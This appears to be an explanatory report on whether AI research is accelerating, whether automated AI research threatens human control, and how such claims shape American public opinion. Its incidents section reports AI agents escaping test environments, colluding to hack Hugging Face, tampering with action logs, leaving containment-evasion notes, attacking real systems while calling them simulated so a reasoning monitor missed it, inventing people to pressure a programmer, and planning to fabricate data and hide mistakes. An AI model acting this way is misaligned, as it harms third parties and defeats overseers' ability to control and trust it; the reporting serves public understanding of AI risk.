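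*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%. The standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models get more computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

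This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI speeding up the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so the earlier line was unusually flat. Co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its staff had accumulated and used computing power it had not been able to exploit before. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation.

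Later comparisons give this some support. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's updated estimate that the decline in OpenAI's loss sped up by a factor of 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. METR thinks this difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat beforehand, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different texts, so their curves are not directly comparable.

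The bend also doesn't appear in two measures of what finished models can do, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's similar index. Three METR researchers suggested a reason on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer, as when they reason through a problem at length. Improvements of the second kind can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Techkoll quotes him as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in ability with almost no change in loss.

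OpenAI's data therefore show that its pretraining improved sharply, but not how much of the improvement came from AI. The data also fit two straight lines, one steeper than the other, whereas a compounding process would produce a curve that keeps getting steeper.

### How returns to research effort decide the outcome

Economists study the difference between a one-time and a compounding speed-up with a model of how research turns effort into new ideas. Applied to AI software, it is

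growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the software, or how much a laboratory gets out of a given amount of computing power. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computation, A doubles. L is research labour, whether from people or AI systems, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same workforce improves the software half as fast once the software's level has doubled. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β.

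As long as people supply the labour, L grows only as fast as the laboratory hires. Full automation changes this. When A doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L doubles too. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each software improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, the extra researchers can't keep up with the growing difficulty of the work, and growth slows down. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

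Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A after full automation takes 12 months. If r is 1.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, so the next takes 1.23 times as long. The table gives the length of each doubling in months.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total for all five |
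|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 95 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. They take less than three years if r is 1.5 and almost eight if r is 0.7. The first doubling takes the same time in every row, so it can't be used to estimate r. If the top row continued, A would double infinitely many times within 41 months. No real process can do that, so some limit that the formula leaves out would have to slow the growth before then.

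An r below 1 doesn't rule out a large speed-up. The table assumes a fixed number of chips, but companies keep buying more. Suppose r is 0.7 and the supply of chips doubles every year. Software progress would then settle at about 2.3 doublings a year. If people still did the research and their number doubled every year, it would settle at 0.7 doublings a year. In this case, full automation would permanently more than triple the pace of software progress, but the pace would then stop rising.

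#### Estimates of r

Estimates of r for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Values above 1 favour compounding, but these estimates are weak evidence, for several reasons.

Small errors in counting research labour can greatly change the estimate of r. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the labour. If software doubles every year and the workforce every 18 months, r is 1.5. But if better tools also made each researcher more productive, the effective workforce might have doubled every nine months, and r would be only 0.75. Nobody has a good record of how much effective labour has gone into a field of AI over the years.

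The number of researchers and the amount of computing power have also grown together, so some of the progress that seems to come from more researchers may come from the extra experiments that more computing power allowed. In the formula that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power has the remaining 0.45. If the estimates assume that all the progress came from labour, multiplying them by 0.55 lowers the range to about 0.7 to 1.0, which mostly favours a slowdown. That correction may be too large, because better software also lets the same chips run more experiments.

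The estimates also describe research by people in particular subfields, and r may be different for a laboratory's work on its largest models. It can fall over time if researchers find the easiest improvements first. An r of 1.2 to 1.9 makes compounding a serious possibility, but the errors are large enough that the true value could be above or below 1.

### Chips, data and the length of training runs

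Adding AI researchers doesn't add chips for their experiments. Cotra's analysis of METR's assessment gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose half of a laboratory's progress used to come from better software and half from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving software takes labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the chips for experiments don't increase, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the range at 4 to 9 times the labour.

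The estimate then rises to about 10, because a laboratory that progresses faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. Cotra calls this very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models. People's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, so the two figures could be close by coincidence. Kwa had guessed in July that a researcher uplift of 3.5 would be enough to double the pace. Cotra's figure is higher partly because Cotra treats the growth of training compute as a separate source of progress that AI doesn't speed up.

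On the same assumptions, doubling the pace a second time would be much harder, because software would have to improve seven times as fast as it originally did. That would take 49 times the original labour, even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra nevertheless thinks the process could compound extremely quickly, because better models will keep raising the uplift. A naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds gives superintelligence within a year. This is consistent with the arithmetic only if AI labour grows fast enough to outweigh the shortage of chips, or if better software lets experiments use much less computing power.

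Better AI can also lead to more chips, but more slowly. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue from AI pays for more computing power.

The evidence on data is mixed. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026, which suggests that a lack of good text had not stopped pretraining from improving, though the test used only code. Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text. Companies can produce many tasks for programming and mathematics, but the gains may not extend to areas where they have not produced them. Epoch AI thinks this may be why progress on WeirdML V2 has not accelerated, since that test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If each new area needs its own training tasks, people or AI systems will have to keep making them.

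Long training runs also set a minimum time for some improvements. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. In the illustration with r at 1.5, the fifth doubling takes only three months, so a laboratory would need the next improvement before it had finished training a model with the last one. It could shorten the runs by training smaller models or using more efficient software, or it could keep improving a model after pretraining. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, dprkay infers that two of the unreleased models in METR's graph are alternative versions of released ones. Their scores differ from the released models' by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. Gains of that size don't require a new pretraining run, but they are small.

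None of these limits looks absolute, but they make the simple formula too optimistic for a laboratory where AI labour grows much faster than everything else.

### One step or a rising curve

AI progress has roughly doubled its pace before without an intelligence explosion. In September 2024, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. After the speedup, progress continued at a steady rate. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain the speedup.

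The writer nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same event that OpenAI went through earlier. A comment on METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, separates the index by company. The 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no sign of it. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but in late 2025, with a fairly straight trend before and after. Since each company sped up once, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should need a different cause from OpenAI's.

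This is a good reason not to treat a doubled pace as proof that AI is driving progress. It also fits METR's view that other factors influenced the start of the acceleration, though METR concluded that AI is now responsible for most of it. METR's staff had seen evidence that nostalgebraist had not, so their judgement deserves some weight, but readers cannot decide between the two explanations because of the redactions.

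The shape of the curve is also uncertain. When dprkay redrew METR's graph, the data also fitted a sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The jump would be a one-time gain from a bigger model, and only the faster progress after it could reflect continuing help from AI. There are too few models to tell whether this version, METR's, or a gentle upward curve is right.

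Even a real upward curve for the whole industry might not come from compounding. Todd's example is the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, which grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at 10 times, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. An index of the best AI models can bend upwards for a similar reason when a faster company overtakes a slower one.

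On the other hand, the formula predicts that a single improvement in tools won't keep the pace doubled. If a new tool makes every researcher ten times as productive and then never gets better, the growth rate jumps, but the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises faster than before, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. To hold the new pace, AI's help has to keep increasing. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace through 2027 without a faster supply of chips, AI will probably have contributed more in each quarter than in the one before.

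That would still not settle whether progress compounds. AI's help can increase because the models are taking over more of the work, but this source of growth ends once they do all of it. From then on, r alone determines whether the AI workforce can keep accelerating its own progress. No company has reached full automation, so even perfect data on the past two years could not show directly what happens after it.

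Some future results could still help show whether the speed-up was a one-time step. If METR repeated its assessment in late 2027 and found progress at three or four times the old rate, with no faster growth in training compute, it would be hard to argue that it was. The case for continuing acceleration would be stronger if the estimate that includes all developers' models also rose from 1.4, and if tasks without a clear measure of success showed the same acceleration. A second downward bend in OpenAI's loss curve would be stronger evidence than the first, because the company could not attribute it to another two-year backlog. If progress stayed at about twice the old rate, or slowed back towards the old rate, that would support the sceptics.

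The most direct test would track A by recording how much computing power a laboratory needs to train a model of fixed ability and how long that amount takes to halve. If the halving time kept shrinking while chips and staff grew as before, software progress would be compounding. A benchmark index can't replace this measure because it has no natural unit, so gaining twice as many points a year need not mean that the software improves twice as fast. Anthropic has estimates of its algorithmic progress, but it redacted them along with other evidence.

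Without such figures, outsiders would notice compounding late. In the illustration with r at 1.5, the growth rate rises by 41% during the first year. METR's interval for its main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so wide that a change of that size could go unnoticed. Greenblatt, like the AI Futures Project, underestimated the acceleration, expecting only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Those misses are a reason to expect more speed than forecasters did, but they concern how large the acceleration is, not whether it compounds.

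## Whether AI that builds AI would escape human control

AI research could accelerate for years while people remained able to stop it, and people could lose control of AI systems that had never helped improve AI. Arguments on both sides often merge the claims that AI will take over AI research, that this will cause an intelligence explosion, and that humans will then lose control. Hinton's 2023 warning that AI might escape by modifying itself put self-improvement and escape in one sentence, and many later reports did the same.

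### Each without the others

Automated research under human direction already exists to a large extent. An OpenAI employee quoted by Scribner said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. AI systems run the experiments and correct much of their own work, but people direct them. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who was about to join OpenAI, says in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve. Even full automation would not bring an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI workforce.

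Nobody has yet seen very fast progress and working oversight continue together for a long period. Mathematics in autumn 2026 is a small example of the combination, since a program had checked many of the AI-written proofs. But a proof checker only confirms the result and doesn't monitor what an agent did on the computer while looking for it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more typical case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. The oversight worked, but only after something had gone wrong. The company also had time to stop and fix the problems, and it might have much less time in an intelligence explosion.

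Software caused serious harm without improving itself long before language models existed. In 1988 a graduate student released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, recalls that within a day it had infected some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune on what Anthropic called the first documented large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, in which people directed an existing model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts to misuse Claude in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biology. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower possibility, in which institutions delegate so many decisions to AI that people gradually lose real influence without any dramatic failure.

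An AI that escaped human control might not want to improve itself, although the usual argument is that it would, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that a more capable successor would threaten the original AI for the same reasons that it would threaten people. For example, if an AI that gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself builds a better AI with the same rule, the two will compete for steel. Salib expects systems of roughly human ability to recognise this danger before they can prevent it, and therefore to prefer a pause.

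This argument does little to rule out the loop in today's laboratories, where people decide to train the next model. A model that held back its research to prevent a successor would be defying its developers, which would itself be a failure of control. Salib doesn't offer the argument as reassurance, and concludes that regulators should pay more attention to other dangers, such as hacking and deception by systems that never improve themselves.

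### How automated research could raise the risk

Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion would make several existing dangers worse. The simplest reason is lack of time. If AI advanced ten times faster than it does now, the six months a regulator might take to write a safety rule would bring five years of progress at today's pace. AI might speed up defence as much as attack in computer security, but it might not in biology, because viruses spread by themselves while people have to make, distribute and administer vaccines.

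Automation could also weaken oversight. People who no longer write code, plan experiments or read the results have fewer chances to notice faults, and may eventually lose the expertise to recognise them. Companies can use AI to monitor AI, but nobody knows how to make this reliable. In one security exercise in 2026, an Anthropic model attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, it missed the case because it relied on the model's claim that the systems were simulated. Another kind of monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

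A flawed system could also pass its flaws on to its successors. Models already produce training data and help write tests, and Scribner mentions research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data. If a model that misreads evidence also writes its successor's tests, those tests may not reveal the same fault in the successor. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system, one that does not behave as its developers intend, could "poison" the next one in this way.

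So far, faults have not simply accumulated. Anthropic found that its released models had generally become less prone to twisting evidence in favour of continuing a task. In a simulation of the exercise, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The company thinks changes to training helped, though it found no definite cause for the original fault. People looked for the fault and chose the corrections, so the improvement doesn't show what would happen if AI did both.

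Power could become more concentrated even if every AI system obeyed its owner, and most people could lose control over those who control the AI. Chan and colleagues describe a state that turns a modest military lead into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to strike first. A few people with secret access to the best models could use them to influence key officials. Automating government would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs.

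Chan and colleagues also list reasons the effects might be milder. AI could become superhuman in only a few fields at first, which would give society more time. New technologies would still need slow experiments, specialised materials and legal approval. AI could speed up safety research and help institutions adapt. If many countries and companies had similar systems, none could easily dominate the others. Some advances might also help defenders more than attackers.

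Superhuman hacking would be dangerous even if AI were good at nothing else. Spreading strong models widely would limit any one owner's power but would also give more people the means to do harm. Faster safety research would depend partly on research judgement, which is still a weakness of today's models. Delays in the physical world are a reason to expect slow effects on medicine or industry, but they do little to slow an attack carried out over the internet. Chan and colleagues consider the severe outcomes uncertain but likely enough to need urgent attention.

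### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards loosened, when agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated, and *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes one of the investigators, Cotra, on what they found. OpenAI had meant to keep 1,200 agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them worked together on the attack to find a way to cheat on their test. The known damage was limited to some credentials and internal data.

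Anthropic then found four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. At the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented people to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code. *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the programmer refused.

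None of this was about AI building better AI. News coverage linked the two subjects partly because the incidents came only a few weeks after Anthropic's essay on self-improvement, and partly because Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, "apparently for future versions of itself", about getting free of the company's internal constraints. Schlak opened an article on self-improvement with these notes, describing them as a guide to breaking free that a program had written for its successors, and then turned to the Hugging Face attack. Schlak noted that nobody knew whether the same models were involved in both.

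Other writers made the connection more directly. In *OpenAI's AI Caught Leaving Notes for Its Future Self*, Pereira (2026) wondered what would happen once AI began teaching the next AI. According to the summary of Scribner's article on recursive self-improvement (RSI), recent cyber threats "hint at RSI". In November, the one-sentence summary of Walsh's (2026) *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* combined Claude's 80% share of code, fears of self-improvement and agents testing safeguards.

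The phrase "future versions" was especially misleading in a separate case that OpenAI disclosed in September. Сизов (2026) reported it under the headline *OpenAI спіймав своїх моделей на тому, що вони залишали записки наступникам* ("OpenAI caught its models leaving notes to successors"). A long-running agent can't keep its whole history in view, so it condenses the older parts into a summary and continues from there. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes added reminders to hide mistakes from the user. One agent could not find the historical figures for a financial model, so it planned to make up plausible ones and admit this only if asked. This deception is a good reason for concern, but the "successor" was the same model continuing the same task, not a more advanced model that it was teaching.

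Less is known about the notes in the Reuters report. The forum post *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* asked for more details before anyone drew large conclusions. If a later model read the notes, it might learn how to get around a restriction, but that would not make it better at building AI.

The incidents therefore provide no evidence that AI progress compounds, but they do matter for automated research. OpenAI reports that its long-running model also looked for ways to act outside its test environment while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model. The speedrun is a form of AI research, so a laboratory can't assume that an automated researcher will stay within the limits it sets. If agents cheat and corrupt the test scores, the laboratory may also use wrong findings to train its next model.

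How close the incidents came to a lasting loss of control is a matter of judgement, since nobody has a scale for measuring it. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking into other systems and breaking out of a test environment, which have both happened, from fully escaping and infiltrating an organisation from the inside, which have not. Cotra, who had studied the agents' messages and had expected something much less serious, was more alarmed. Some agents had given up their own chance of success to help the group, and Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from earlier cases of cheating to a full AI takeover.

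### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many experts object to the word "rogue" because it suggests rebellion. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, said OpenAI's agent had cheated to complete a task it was given. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the BBC that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed, who reports the remark, adds that human-like language benefits the companies, since people hold them less responsible if their products seem to act on their own.

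There is good evidence of human failures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security months before the attack, and the executives replied that testing had to move quickly to meet release dates. Salvaggio's *Models Don't Go Rogue*, in Cybernetic Forests, lists other decisions that the word "rogue" obscures: OpenAI removed safeguards, set some tasks that no model had ever solved and did not monitor the agents. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident.

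But these failures don't fully explain what the models did. In July, Anthropic also attributed its incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, after staff reran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Seth's remark from early August is hard to reconcile with these results.

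Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, cooperated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did cooperate and, according to Chan and colleagues, also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" only in the sense that a simple instruction to solve a task led to behaviour OpenAI clearly had not intended. That narrower meaning fits the evidence without implying malice or excusing the people who left the agents unsupervised.

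### "It is only coding"

AI can be dangerous even if it is only a coding tool. Newport wrote in July that the Hugging Face attack resulted from OpenAI's sloppiness and gave people outside cybersecurity little to worry about. Newport explained that the test measures how well coding tools can attack software instead of creating it. The explanation is good, but it undermines the reassurance, because if the same skill serves both purposes, better coding agents will also be better hacking agents unless their safeguards hold. Marcus described Anthropic's faster coding as entirely under human control, which was not true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

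In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom objects to the same kind of reassurance from another cybersecurity expert, who stressed that the models had not developed an agenda of their own. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into paper clips. It never changes its goal or wishes anyone harm. Haggstrom argues that if this machine has not gone rogue either, then being told that an AI has not gone rogue gives us no reason to relax.

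Newport is right that a conscious machine isn't needed to explain the incident, and the known damage was small. But Hobbhahn thinks OpenAI was lucky that its agents attacked another AI company instead of ordinary people. Small damage in one case is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do in a hospital's or bank's computers.

Even people who think an intelligence explosion is impossible have good reason to want companies to isolate their tests and monitor their agents, because those measures address systems that already exist. Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider limiting how much AI abilities may increase within a given period. That proposal is harder to defend to someone who expects progress to stay slow.

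## How the claim affects public fear and politics

Most Americans are worried about AI, but nobody has measured how much of that worry comes from hearing that AI writes its own code. Pollsters mostly ask about AI in general, and researchers have tested the effects of other alarming stories. Politicians have begun to warn specifically about self-improving AI, and critics suspect that AI companies profit from the alarm.

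### What the polls asked

In a poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans called the pace too fast.

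This unease began before the summer's news. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% gave much the same answer between 17 and 23 February. Between the two polls, Anthropic published its essay on self-improvement and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while almost everyone in the later poll chose an answer, but a large swing in opinion would probably still have shown up. The headlines about GPT-5.3-Codex came out shortly before Pew's survey, so these two polls can't show whether those headlines had any effect.

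The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about a much more extreme danger: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, it reported that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which gives the widely quoted total of 73%. The words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could reasonably be somewhat concerned, and so could someone who expects it within ten years.

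Headlines tend to blur the difference between believing that AI could cause a disaster and being terrified of it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), for example, covered a Politico poll about whether AI could destroy humanity.

The answers people can choose from also affect the result. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys of general attitudes to AI. Of the 3,488 people Pew surveyed in June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. The gap was much smaller in March, when Quinnipiac asked 1,397 people whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives; 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. Of the 2,545 people Ipsos surveyed in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called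 it "extremely good".

Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, and they have grown more common. Pew found about two concerned people for every excited one in 2021, and now finds more than five.

Roser included only surveys of randomly chosen people, because polls that anyone can sign up for may be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly chosen panel the same question, 3% agreed.

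Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. Ipsos found a similar divide in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

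Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to calm people either. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Claims about self-improving AI have circulated in many countries, including China, so they are unlikely to explain these differences by themselves. They may have been more prominent in American news, but the surveys did not track what people had read.

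### Polls that mention self-improvement

No published poll seems to test the phrase "AI is writing its own code" on its own. The closest are three online polls, all from organisations that want stricter rules for AI. ControlAI, a British campaign group, worked with the polling company YouGov on *2025 Poll Results* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit that Aguirre heads, commissioned *AI Principles* (2026). *AI Toplines* (2026) is from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in the United States.

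| Poll | When and who | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16–17 January 2025, 2,344 UK adults | Prohibiting AI that could recursively self-improve | 63% in favour |
| FLI | 19–20 February 2026, 1,004 likely US voters | A rule against designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 76% agreed |
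| AIPI | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | A statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed | 84% agreed |

Only the British poll has a separate result for self-improvement. More people wanted to prohibit AI that could break out of its environment (75%) than AI that could improve itself, and slightly fewer wanted to prohibit AI smarter than humans (60%). The poll took place more than a year before the GPT-5.3-Codex headlines, so it can't show their effect. People can also support a ban without being afraid. Many had probably never heard of recursive self-improvement, and asking whether to prohibit something suggests that it is dangerous.

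The American polls are harder to interpret. FLI combined four abilities in one sentence, and a person who cared only about keeping AI away from nuclear weapons would have agreed with it. AIPI asked people whether they agreed with a statement that presented the danger as fact ("there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems") and called for Congress to act. On a more neutral question, 56% of the same people were more concerned about AI and 18% were more excited.

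The same poll also shows that support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI depends on the alternative. When people had to choose between the ban and no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban. Only 21% did when the alternative was a set of compulsory safety measures.

Polls showing opposition to superintelligence don't measure whether people think coding agents will lead to it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. In an earlier survey by FLI (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults wanted advanced AI to develop slowly under heavy regulation, although a majority expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway.

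### What experiments have tested

Researchers need experiments, not just polls, to show that a particular message makes people afraid. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in the journal PNAS, with 10,800 participants in total. They gave participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about current harms, which worried participants much more than extinction did.

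Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Their result is good evidence that individual readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, points out that institutions may behave differently. A government with one AI committee and a limited budget could neglect present harms even if its citizens did not.

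Saying that AI "writes its own code" also makes it sound like a person at work. *AnthroScore* (2024) used a language model to measure how strongly the wording around a technical term suggests a human being, and found that headlines use such humanlike wording more than scientific papers do. Critics often assume that this wording leads people to overestimate what AI can do.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 815 people in the United States. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films, and produced two versions of each with the same facts. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like versions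 were read by 366 people and the plain ones by 352, seven or eight pages in each case. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, including one about whether humans might one day be unable to turn AI off.

A statistical comparison favoured the conclusion that human-like language had little or no immediate effect on these opinions. A further 97 people read unedited articles on the dangers of AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially, and they began to describe AI in more human terms. The method could therefore detect a change in opinion, even in a group about a quarter the size of each of the others.

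The study is limited as evidence about headlines. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, so their results apply to careful readers of long passages. Most people who saw the claim that an AI had "built itself" probably read only one line. Repeated exposure over years might also have an effect that one session can't produce.

These experiments suggest that the content of a message matters more than whether AI is the subject of the sentence. "AI is writing its own code" differs from "engineers use AI to write code" in both respects, since it makes AI the subject and also suggests a new and alarming ability. If the phrase frightens people, the suggested ability is the more likely reason, though this is an inference from other texts. A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read that engineers used a model to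 debug its training, that the model helped build itself, or that it built itself, and then ask everyone how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

### Jobs, incidents and party politics

Even if such an experiment found a strong effect, the phrase might explain little of the fear in the polls, because people have many other reasons to worry. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. It quotes a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who wants AI to slow down chiefly because he fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, a worry that does not depend on AI improving itself.

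In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to hurt people. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll had people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Humans can do such harm with a model that has never improved itself.

Real incidents are another likely cause. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to recent warnings about rogue agents, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. But the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, so the summer's events didn't visibly change this opinion. They may have affected fears of extinction, which that question didn't measure.

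Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar partisan gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

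Conservatives did not become more worried, so news about self-improvement may not frighten everyone who sees it. They may also have seen less of it, since the two groups often follow different media. People may also adopt the views of politicians they trust. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and a science teacher in Utah told Ortutay and Sanders that his opposition to regulation frustrated her. Distrust of the industry may also contribute, since 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

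Several news reports nevertheless linked public fear to AI leaders' warnings. Landymore's article presented the Politico poll as a sign that Americans believed AI leaders' claims about destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) more carefully placed the result "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", which describes only the order of events. A poll taken after a warning can't show how people would have answered without it.

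### From headlines to governments and courts

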